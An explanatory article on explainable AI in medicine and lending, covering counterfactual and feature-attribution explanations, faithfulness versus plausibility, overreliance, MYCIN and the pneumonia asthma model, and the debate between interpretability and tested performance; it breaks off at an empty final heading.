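# Public understanding of why AI systems reach their conclusions

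## What it means to know why an AI system gave an answer

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now suggest diagnoses, score loan applications, screen emergency calls and answer questions on almost any subject. The doctor, borrower or chatbot user can usually see what went in and what came out, but cannot follow the steps between. Researchers call such a system a black box. A large field of research, mostly called "explainable AI" or "interpretability", tries to reveal those steps or at least to give reasons for individual outputs. Lawyers argue over whether people have a right to those reasons, and psychologists study how people interpret them.

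Knowing how an AI system reached an answer can mean several things, and people who disagree about its importance often have different meanings in mind. A person may know how that kind of system works in general, meaning what data it takes in, how engineers built it, and what sort of calculation it runs. She may know why it produced a particular output. Or she may know how often it has been right on cases like hers.

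In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi use a credit score to distinguish how a system works in general from why it reached a particular decision. Before any decision, a lender can tell an applicant what types of data the system considers, what the score is for and how it may affect her interest rate. The lender can tell her how her own data affected her score only after the decision, though she can work this out in advance if the rule is simple and the lender publishes all of it. Even with all this information, she might not know how often the scores are right.

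### A score that anyone can read

A hypothetical hospital uses a score to decide which patients to refer to a specialist. Patients get 2 points for being over 65, 3 for fast breathing and 4 for low blood pressure, and the hospital refers anyone with 5 or more.

| Patient | Age | Breathing | Blood pressure | Total | Referral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70, fast breathing | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
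| 60, fast breathing | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | No |
| 70, normal breathing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |
| 70, fast breathing, low blood pressure | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | Yes |

The 70-year-old patient with fast breathing scores 5, so the hospital refers her. That is the whole reason, and anyone with the rule and her chart can check it. The same rule also provides a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the output to change. At 60 she would have scored 3, and the hospital would not have referred her.

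Reading the rule also shows that the hospital in effect refers anyone with at least two of the three signs, because no single sign reaches 5 points and any two do. The differences between 2, 3 and 4 points therefore never change a decision. Breathing gave this patient more points than age did, but without either one the patient would not have been referred. Even in a sum this small, asking what counted most gives a different answer from asking what would have changed the outcome.

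Nobody can tell from the rule alone whether the score is any good. Doctors have a real score much like this one, called qSOFA. As *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* describes it, qSOFA gives one point each for an altered mental state, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or below and a breathing rate of 22 or more a minute. Two points mark a patient with an infection as more likely to do badly. Yet the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* recommend any of four other scores over qSOFA as a single tool to screen hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to NEJM Clinician, this is because qSOFA is less sensitive, so it misses more of the patients who have sepsis. The other scores are simple checklists too, and researchers had to count patients to find the difference. Which score did better depended on what they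 counted. In a meta-analysis of 229,480 patients that *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* reports, one of the other scores was better at detecting sepsis, while qSOFA was better at predicting death in hospital.

An AI system can also have a good track record without giving reasons for its answers. Some systems can tell from a photograph of the retina whether the eye is a man's or a woman's. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) cites one with an "area under the curve" of 0.97, which means that, given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it rates the man's as more likely to be male about 97 times in 100. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance. Yamashita and colleagues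 write that it remains unclear which features the system uses, even after researchers have tried heat maps and quantitative analysis.

An AI system's track record can depend on the cases used to test it. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a system that correctly identified sex in 86.5% of photographs from the same source as its training data. Its accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from a specialist eye centre, and to 69.4% on those where disease affected the centre of the retina.

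A person can know how an AI system works in general without knowing why it gave a particular answer, and the reverse is also possible. An engineer may be able to describe exactly how she trained a system and have no idea why it classified one retina as female. A patient may know that she was referred because of her age and breathing, yet know nothing about how the hospital scores anyone else.

### Why this fails for a neural network

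The retina systems are neural networks, which are also scoring systems. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function. The results of one such layer feed the next, and after many layers the network produces a final number. A person chose the hospital score's three weights, but a network can have millions or more, and a training procedure sets them by repeatedly adjusting each one in whichever direction reduces the errors on a large collection of examples. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on large amounts of text and runs this kind of calculation every time it adds a piece of text to its answer.

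Developers can print every weight in a network and repeat every multiplication, but the numbers in the middle need not stand for anything as clear as fast breathing. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel argues that all the information that produced the output is there, but not always in the form of reasons that a human, however skilled, could understand as an explanation. Speed is not the obstacle, because although even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for a person to follow live, Creel points out that the person can still go over it afterwards. She also separates the algorithm that guides the learning from the procedure that the system ends up with. Engineers write and understand the learning algorithm, but they may not understand the procedure it produces.

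A system can also be a black box because a firm keeps its rule secret or publishes it in a form that customers cannot follow. The hospital score, for example, would be a black box to a patient who never saw the rule. Clear disclosure fixes this problem but does not make the network any less opaque.

One response is to use only models that a person can read. Yamashita and colleagues did this with photographs of the retina. They measured 42 features of each photograph and combined them in a weighted sum, which identified sex with 80.4% accuracy in people over 40. Because they could read the weights, they could also say that women had more oval optic discs, blood vessels closer to the centre of the retina and a greener colour around the disc. Their model was apparently less accurate than the network, though 80.4% and the network's 0.97 are different measures on different groups of people. Amann,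 Vetter and colleagues (2022) note in *To explain or not to explain?* that even a model of this type stays readable only while it is fairly simple.

### What developers offer instead

The other response is to keep the network and add an explanation, which can be anything a person sees as the reason for a particular output.

A feature attribution scores how much each input counted toward the answer. One common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the network on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights are the scores, and the sum is a small, readable model that approximates the network for cases close to the original. Another method, SHAP, adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages those changes over the possible orders.

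The hospital score shows how the averaging works. Suppose a patient starts with no signs. Adding age over 65 changes nothing, but then adding fast breathing makes the hospital refer her, so breathing gets all the credit, a score of 1. In the opposite order, age gets it. Averaging gives age and breathing ½ each and blood pressure 0, whereas the points favour breathing over age by 3 to 2. Both sets of numbers are correct, because the points divide up the total score and the averages divide up the decision.

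A heat map is a feature attribution for images. The software may cover one patch of the picture at a time and record how much the output changes, or it may work back through the network's layers to find where a small change to the picture would change the output most. It then colours the regions with the highest scores. The colours show which regions mattered but not what about them mattered.

To produce a counterfactual explanation, software searches for a small change to the inputs that would flip the output. Amann and colleagues observe that these explanations resemble the way people explain things to each other, and that useful ones can be difficult to compute and require a lot of computing power. The smallest change may not help the person concerned. For example, a 70-year-old patient can't act on being told that the output would be different if they were 60.

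Some AI systems explain their answers in writing. Some developers have trained a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, and attached it to the system. A language model can write the explanation itself, either as step-by-step text before or with its answer, which researchers call reasoning text or chain of thought, or as a justification afterwards if the user asks for one. All of these explanations are generated text, not a record of the system's calculation.

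### Faithful and plausible

An explanation that approximates or describes a network can be wrong about how the network works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out a distinction that researchers still use between whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it accurately reflects how the system reached its output, and whether it is plausible, meaning it convinces people.

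Suppose the 70-year-old patient has pneumonia, and a text generator attached to the hospital score produces the sentence "referred because of pneumonia". Her doctor would find that convincing, and she does have pneumonia, but the score has no entry for it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct without being faithful, if the system reached the same conclusion another way. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached reason for the real one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

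People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the system well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Testing whether users do better with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the punctuation unconvincing and make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

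A test that an explanation might fail can help show whether it is correct. If a heat map marks certain words as decisive, for example, a researcher can erase them and see whether the output changes. Tests of this sort have shown some stated reasons to be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires such a test for explanations in general, because a check that could never refute an explanation would pass almost anything. The paper treats faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the system's calculation, as a matter of degree, since any explanation simple enough to read leaves out part of that calculation.

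### Understanding, reliance and overreliance

Even a faithful explanation can fail to help its reader understand the system. Everyone who uses a system has a mental model of it, an idea of how it works that lets them guess what it will do. But users can overestimate how good their model is. Psychologists call it the illusion of understanding when people believe they understand something better than they do. The illusion shrinks when people try to explain how the thing works.

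Researchers test whether people understand an AI system, rather than just feel that they do, by asking them to predict what it will do. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave 340 people explanations of AI systems that classified wines or mushrooms, then asked them to work out the system's output for a given case and to change one input so that the output flipped. For a hospital's system, the first task would mean adding 2 and 4 to get 6 and concluding that the hospital would refer a man of 66 with low blood pressure. People did worse at flipping the output, which requires them to reason backwards from the result.

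Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested what 200 people read into explanations. The models were simple and the explanations faithful, so false explanations could not have caused any mistakes. Participants still inferred things that the explanations did not contain, most readily from the types that were easiest to understand. Those who read too much into an explanation were also more confident than those who saw its limits. The hospital patient could make the same mistake if the counterfactual "at 60, no referral" led her to think that age counted most, when her breathing had added more points.

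In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance, which is what people do with an output, from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a doctor who follows an incorrect AI diagnosis. They also count handing over a decision that one should have kept as overreliance. One common cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence that one has or could get. Ibrahim and colleagues add that language models make overreliance harder to measure because an answer may be partly correct, or may concern a life choice with no agreed right answer.

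A user can overrely on an AI system and still get good results. If the system is right in 90 cases out of 100, a user who accepts every answer is right 90 times and overrelies 10 times. She has not shown what Raees and Papangelis call appropriate reliance, which is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones and act on the difference. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), most attempts to reduce overreliance either push people to weigh the evidence themselves or use explanations to try to help them understand the system better.

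People also reject correct outputs, which is called underreliance. In Copenhagen, an AI system analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest. Dispatchers correctly identify about 75% of cardiac arrests. On past calls, the system identified more of them, and faster. But Amann and colleagues report that in a randomised trial, dispatchers with the system did not recognise a significantly larger share than dispatchers without it. The dispatchers knew how well the system had performed in tests but rarely acted adequately on its alerts. Amann and colleagues suspect a lack of trust, which might have come from the many false alarms or from the lack of reasons given with the alerts. The trial did not compare alerts with and without reasons, so it cannot establish which was the cause.

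### The dispute

People who think an AI system's reasons must be visible can cite Copenhagen as a warning about unexplained alerts. People who think tested performance is enough can reply that the dispatchers needed fewer false alarms, and that a convincing explanation may make a wrong output harder to spot. A newer disagreement is about AI that explains itself in words. Optimists expect that anyone will be able to ask a system why it gave an answer and get a usable reply, while sceptics expect fluent text that makes people feel they understand when they do not. These disagreements are partly about values, such as whether a hospital or a lender owes a person reasons even when the reasons would change nothing. But much depends on facts: whether the reasons given reflect how the system reached its answer, whether people such as doctors and patients catch more errors when they see them, whether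 people legally entitled to reasons can use them, and what people already believe about how these systems work, which surveys try to measure.

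## The view that people must be able to see the reasons

The demand for visible reasons is older than today's neural networks. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that asked doctors about patients with infections, then produced a diagnosis and recommended a treatment. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes a separate part of the program that explained and justified what it had done. Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules from experts. According to one rule, a bacterium that is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) is probably *Neisseria*. The rule included a number, 0.8, for the strength of the evidence.

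*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows how a doctor could question the program. In the sample session, MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints the rule it is working on. It has already established that the bacterium is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence that the bacterium belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY prints the rule one level up, which uses the family to identify the bacterium.

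HOW works in the other direction. When the doctor types HOW next to the finding about oxygen, the program prints the number of the rule that produced it. When she types it next to the staining result, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question she answered.

MYCIN could do this because it kept a record of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, including the rules that failed. WHY and HOW moved up and down this record and translated the rules into English. The explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, since they displayed the rules that had produced the answer. But MYCIN could not explain why the stain and the shape made *Neisseria* probable. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes this lack of supporting knowledge as a particular problem for students, who did not already know the rules.

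WHY grew out of a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's creators, had added to display the current rule. The team then realised that doctors could use the same display if it were in English.

Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), asked 146 physicians what programs that give medical advice should be able to do. The physicians rated 15 capabilities on a scale from −2 to +2, where a negative number meant unimportant. Explaining diagnoses and treatment decisions scored highest, at 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was.

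Their survey does not quite support that conclusion. The physicians said a program need not be perfect, which is easy to accept because human consultants aren't perfect either. Nobody asked them to choose between a program that explained itself and one that was right more often. The sample was also narrow. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or doctors affiliated with Stanford. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, so most were presumably rating programs they had never worked with.

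### The asthma patients

MYCIN's creators could print its reasons because experts had written its rules. Nobody writes the rules of a system that learns from data, and some of what it learns may be dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. A less accurate method learned readable rules from the data, and one of them was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

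The rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death described a real pattern, even though doctors consider asthma a serious risk for someone with pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get help faster.

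Suppose, for illustration, that 20 in 100 asthma patients with pneumonia would die if sent home, but only 5 in 100 die with intensive care. Among all other pneumonia patients, 11 in 100 die. Because the hospital gives asthma patients intensive care, its records contain only the 5 in 100 rate for them. A model trained on those records will rate asthma patients as safer than average, and a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would raise their death rate from 5 in 100 to 20 in 100.

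Testing the model on past patients would not reveal the problem. Developers normally hold back some of the records and check the model's predictions against them, but the asthma patients in those records also received intensive care, and about 5 in 100 of them died, as the model predicted. A model that correctly treated asthma as dangerous would do worse on this test.

The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, though nobody could look inside to confirm it. They knew ways to repair that fault, but they worried that the networks might have learned other patterns of the same kind, which nobody knew to look for. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also have received extra care, which would have made them look safe in the data. The team chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. It had also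 learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a newer kind of readable model called a generalized additive model. It gives each patient a score by adding up separate terms:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + … + a few terms for pairs of features

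The model learns each *f* from the data as a curve, which a person can view on a graph. A formula then turns the score into a probability of death, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that risk to about 23% or more.

The asthma graph showed the old pattern at once, and the researchers could set the term to zero or redraw the graph so that asthma raised the score. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, and suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate graph looked odd, so they checked the data and found no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered every normal rate as 0.

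Caruana says that deleting asthma from the data before training would not have been a safe fix. He does not explain why, but one likely reason is that a model could learn the same pattern from related entries, such as wheezing. He also points out that the pattern is wrong only for some purposes. An insurer forecasting deaths under current care, for example, should keep it.

The asthma case is good evidence that a model can pass its tests and still be dangerous, and that reading the model can reveal why, but it is weaker evidence that explanations help a doctor treating a patient. The developers who caught the error could read a whole set of rules and ask doctors about a strange one at the next meeting. Even they could not always tell what a graph meant. In one, the risk of death jumped at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might have changed people's activity or health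 insurance, but say they cannot yet tell whether such details are real.

### What the reasons are for

People who say an AI system's reasons must be visible may want them for different purposes, and a reason that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

In the asthma case, a doctor who learns that the system counted asthma as a reassuring sign has grounds to ignore its advice, whereas a bare "low risk" gives her nothing to check. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2026) argues that such explanations matter most where resources are scarce. In a well-equipped hospital, a doctor who doubts an AI system can order another test or ask a specialist. In many poorer places she can do neither, so the explanation may be the only check she has. Researchers have run trials to test whether doctors who see explanations catch more errors.

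People may also need reasons to contest a decision. If a lender turns down an applicant because its records show the wrong income, she can correct the mistake only if she learns that income counted and what figure the lender used. In 1973, the medical computing researcher Anthony Gorry wrote that a program should identify its facts and steps so that an expert could correct them. MYCIN's "You said so" partly served this purpose by showing the doctor that a conclusion rested on her own answer, which she might have mistyped. An applicant who thinks the rule itself is unfair also needs to see the rule, or evidence of how it treats people like her. The law entitles people to some of this information in some cases.

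A third purpose is consent. Patients are supposed to agree to treatment with some understanding of why their doctor recommends it, and a doctor who does not know why an AI system favoured surgery can't tell them. Susanto and colleagues cite studies of AI tools that assess the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, where showing a patient's individual risk factors helped clinicians explain the result to the patient. But a patient may need to know what the system is designed to achieve, which a list of her own risk factors might not show. If it ranks treatments by how long people survive, a patient who would give up some months of life to avoid severe side effects needs to know that.

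*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* argues that physicians must understand why a program's recommendation is appropriate because they are morally and legally responsible for what they do. If a doctor follows advice that she had no way to assess and the patient dies, it seems unfair to blame her, but it may be just as hard to blame anyone else. An investigator would also want to know whether the fault lay in the data, the model or the doctor's use of it. The investigator could spend weeks on a detailed technical record that would not help a doctor while she is treating a patient.

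### What doctors and patients ask for

*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) brings together 44 interview and focus group studies. Clinicians wanted explanations most when an AI system disagreed with them. One clinician who could not tell where a result had come from asked, "How does it know?"

Other participants cared less about explanations. Some thought that testing mattered more, and one doctor said that a good randomised trial "would do the trick for me". Another clinician said that doctors themselves work in "a complete black box" and that nobody questions them. Lebovitz and colleagues studied three radiology departments. All the AI tools were highly accurate, but only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer engaged with theirs. The researchers concluded that clinicians need explanations before they will engage with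 a tool, but that explanations alone are not enough.

Patients asked for accuracy, human oversight and a choice about whether AI was involved in their care. They preferred a human partly because they could ask questions, discuss results and get reassurance. A printed list of factors would not meet that need. One patient said of AI that "you can't hold it responsible".

These studies can show what people say they want, but not how many people want it or whether it would help them. Most of the discussions were about hypothetical systems. Only eight of the studies focused on patients, compared with 20 on clinicians, and Kuo and colleagues say patients were under-represented.

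### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, went further in 2019, arguing that for high-stakes decisions developers should stop adding explanations to black boxes and instead use models that people can read. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the person reading it may not know which.

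For data that come as a table of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure, Rudin disputes the usual reply that readable models are less accurate. Many different models often fit such data about equally well, so she expects at least one of them to be simple.

Caruana and colleagues' results support her on this point. They compared models on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The numbers below are areas under the curve, so higher is better.

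| Model | Can a person read it? | Pneumonia | Return to hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The last two models combine the results of many decision trees, which makes them hard to follow. The readable additive model beat both on pneumonia and practically tied with the better one on returns to hospital. The comparison does not include a neural network, but on the same pneumonia data, the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, and the additive model beat logistic regression by 0.014.

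On another of the 1990s pneumonia datasets, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77, so the team gave up a lot of accuracy when they rejected the network for a more readable model. Caruana and colleagues do not report how the newer model would have done on that dataset. Microsoft, which helped to develop this type of model, claims in *The importance of intelligibility and transparency in machine learning* only that it is as accurate as any other on "many datasets".

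A model can also be readable in principle but too large to read in practice. The one that predicts returns to hospital has more than 4,000 terms, and no doctor will look at a graph of each. Caruana and colleagues instead show the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the top four were all counts of earlier hospital stays. These numbers are exact parts of the score, so they cannot misrepresent the model as an approximation can, but the reader still sees only a small part of the sum. Amann and colleagues note that limits of this kind have led some researchers to ask whether inherently transparent models exist.

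Images and free text are the hardest cases for Rudin's proposal. A table of patients has a column for asthma, and a person can make sense of the graph for that column. A photograph has a brightness value for each point, and a graph for one point would mean nothing, because the same point may show a blood vessel in one photograph and background in the next. Text has a similar problem, since "chest pain" in a doctor's note means the opposite if the word before it is "no".

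One answer is to turn the image or text into named findings and give those to a readable model. The pneumonia data already included findings from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs, and the larger hospital dataset included summaries of doctors' notes. Yamashita and colleagues recently did this with images when they built their retina model from measured features.

This approach loses anything not on the list of findings. Ophthalmologists could not have listed everything the retina networks use, for example, because they apparently can't tell a man's retina from a woman's. Developers could train a network to produce the findings, but then that step becomes the black box. This would still be an improvement, because a doctor can check an X-ray for a finding such as fluid around the lungs, which she can't do with a risk score.

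Rudin and her colleagues have built networks that compare patches of a new picture with patches from training pictures and show the user the matches. The user may still not know whether the network matched the patches by shape, colour or something else.

Neither approach transfers easily to a chatbot. Chatbots take questions on any subject, and nobody can list in advance all the findings that would matter, so developers have mostly kept the network and looked for ways to explain it.

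## The view that tested performance is enough

Other researchers would put effort into testing AI systems rather than explaining them. They argue that a hospital should use a system if trials show it gets better results than the alternatives, even if no one can explain how it works. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known case for this view in 2019, drawing on the history of medicine.

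Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. When London wrote, they had prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism was still uncertain. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer knows the loads on a bridge and the strength of its materials, so her explanation of why it will stand is good evidence that it will. Doctors seldom know enough about the body to reason this way, and London cites Aristotle's remark that people with experience but no theory often do better than people with only theory.

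Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more people taking beta-carotene were developing lung cancer and dying than in the comparison group. London concludes that doctors should trust a treatment because it has passed trials, and that a good explanation of how it works is no substitute.

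The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A doctor who gave a patient aspirin in 1950 did not know how it relieved pain, but she knew she was giving it because the patient had a headache. A doctor using a black-box system may not know why it singled out a particular patient. London replies that doctors often can't fully explain their own judgements of that kind either.

London also reads the asthma case differently. In his view, the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk correctly predicted their risk of death under usual care, which is what its data recorded. The mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home. He wants regulators to approve each system for a specific task, as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers would first test the system on data from varied settings, then run a trial comparing patient outcomes with those under standard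 care.

Such a trial might have exposed the asthma problem, but only by sending patients with asthma home. Caruana's team found it by reading a rule, without putting anyone at risk. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial.

London worries that readers will mistake a model's associations for causes. One model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of returning to hospital. The association may help with prediction, but a doctor cannot learn from it what to change to keep the patient well.

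### False hope

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods give false hope to anyone who wants to check an individual decision. According to Cinà and colleagues' summary of the argument, explanations can help describe how a system behaves in general, but a user with a single case often cannot tell whether the explanation makes sense and falls back on intuition. If a heat map colours a kidney, for example, the doctor cannot tell from the map whether the system responded to the kidney's shape or to something else in the same part of the image.

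The Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar reached a similar conclusion about heat maps in a 2022 study of medical images. He says in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". Ghassemi still wants explanations used to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of one of her talks.

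Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) warn of "ersatz understanding" in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. A doctor who follows an explanation that only approximates a black-box diagnostic system may think she understands the system itself. Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. After a mistake, such an explanation might lead an investigator to look for the cause in the wrong place.

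These arguments don't apply to models that people can read from the start, because the model itself is the explanation. Babic and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think that requiring such models would mean giving up deep learning (large neural networks) and losing accuracy on images and genetic data.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the false-hope argument applies mainly to images, since an entry in a patient's record usually has a clear meaning. If an explanation picks out body mass index and glucose, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible grounds for the prediction, though she can't tell from this whether the prediction was actually based on them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can give users a better working understanding and help doctors justify their decisions. It takes experiments to find out whether such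 explanations also help doctors catch errors.

### Trusting a reliable process

*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls London's position "reliabilism". In philosophy, reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. You can know that the woman across the street is your sister without being able to list the features you recognised, because you are good at recognising her. By the same reasoning, a doctor may be justified in accepting a system's diagnosis because the system is usually right.

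Someone has to establish that a medical AI system is usually right, and this will rarely be the doctor who uses it. Babic and colleagues compare medical AI with prescription drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they know that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and that other experts have examined it. So a patient who trusts her doctor's judgment is also relying on the regulator's.

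The regulator may have had much less evidence for an AI device than for a drug. Babic and colleagues point out that most of the AI devices the FDA had cleared by 2021 came through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. Clearance therefore gave doctors less reason for confidence than a drug's approval would have. Babic and colleagues want regulators to put more weight on trials, at least for higher-risk devices. Anyone who takes tested performance as the standard would have to object to a good deal of AI already in use, however well its conclusions are explained.

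It also matters which cases the system is reliable on. The system that predicted sex from retinal photographs was much less accurate when disease affected the centre of the retina, so its overall accuracy would greatly overstate its reliability for patients with such disease.

### Doctors as black boxes

*The Allure of Simplicity* describes the case for reliabilism as an argument that hospitals should, for consistency, judge AI by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. London extends the comparison to doctors. Patients are often older or sicker than the people in a trial, so a doctor uses her own judgement to adjust the treatment. She may be unable to say exactly what she drew on, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. If someone asks for her reasons, she may construct them after the decision.

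Some people interviewed in the studies that Kuo and colleagues reviewed agree. One researcher called clinicians "black boxes too" because they can hardly explain their diagnoses, and a participant in another study said that a lot of "gut feeling" was involved and sometimes you can tell someone is very sick just by looking. London argues that if hospitals accept this from doctors, they have no good reason to reject a more accurate machine for being opaque. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" and says the double standard would lead to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

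This is a good argument against anyone who objects to opacity as such. Experiments have found that people overrate their understanding of doctors' decisions too, so they may well hold machines to a standard that they only imagine doctors meet. A machine is also easier to test, because a developer can run it on thousands of past cases and count the errors, which nobody does for most doctors.

But the argument leaves out differences between doctors and machines. A colleague can ask a doctor whether she noticed that the patient is pregnant, and the doctor can reconsider her decision even if she explained it incompletely. Many AI systems can't take in a fact that their designers did not provide for. A fault in a widely used system also reaches every hospital that installs it, whereas a doctor's blind spot affects mainly her own patients.

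Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison with drugs for another reason. Medicine already demands different levels of understanding for different tools. Hospitals, for example, let only specialists operate radiography machines, because the machines can go wrong in ways that the operator must understand. The researchers add that when nobody knows why a treatment works, doctors should treat this as a gap to close, not as a precedent.

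### What an average can hide

Trial results are averages, and a system can improve the average while harming some patients. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma, and a hospital tries a system that wrongly sends those 100 home but improves care for everyone else. The death counts below are invented.

| Patients | Usual care | With the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 with asthma | 5 | 20 |
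| 900 without asthma | 99 | 81 |
| All 1,000 | 104 | 101 |

The system saves three lives overall, but four times as many asthma patients die. A doctor who knew only the overall result would have had no reason to keep those patients in hospital, but might have done so after seeing that the system treated asthma as a sign of lower risk.

Publishing results for each group of patients would address the problem in the table if somebody thought to separate out asthma, but nobody can do this for every group, and small groups give unreliable figures. If a test includes only 20 patients with a rare condition, a system that is wrong for one in ten such patients will still get all 20 right about one time in eight. Wilkinson, Arnold and colleagues (2020), in *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine*, are sceptical that machine learning will overcome such limits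 by predicting how each patient will respond to treatment.

Explanations do not remove the problem either, because a doctor can use one to spot an exception only if it accurately reflects how the system reached its conclusion and she knows enough to see what is wrong with that reasoning.

Trials also have practical limits. Cinà and colleagues note that they are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can soon be out of date. Amann and colleagues say that people who use a black box in a trial have to trust it before the trial has shown that they should, and that the trial will fail if they don't. They think the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts failed for this reason.

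Amann and colleagues even suggest that patients might do better if the dispatchers were left out of the decision. Without reasons for an alert, a dispatcher can only follow it or ignore it. If the system detects more cardiac arrests than she does, following it nearly every time would probably give the best results, but then she would no longer be treating it as advice. Someone who cares only about tested performance may accept this, but a hospital that holds the dispatcher responsible for the decision will find it harder to accept.

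### After the test

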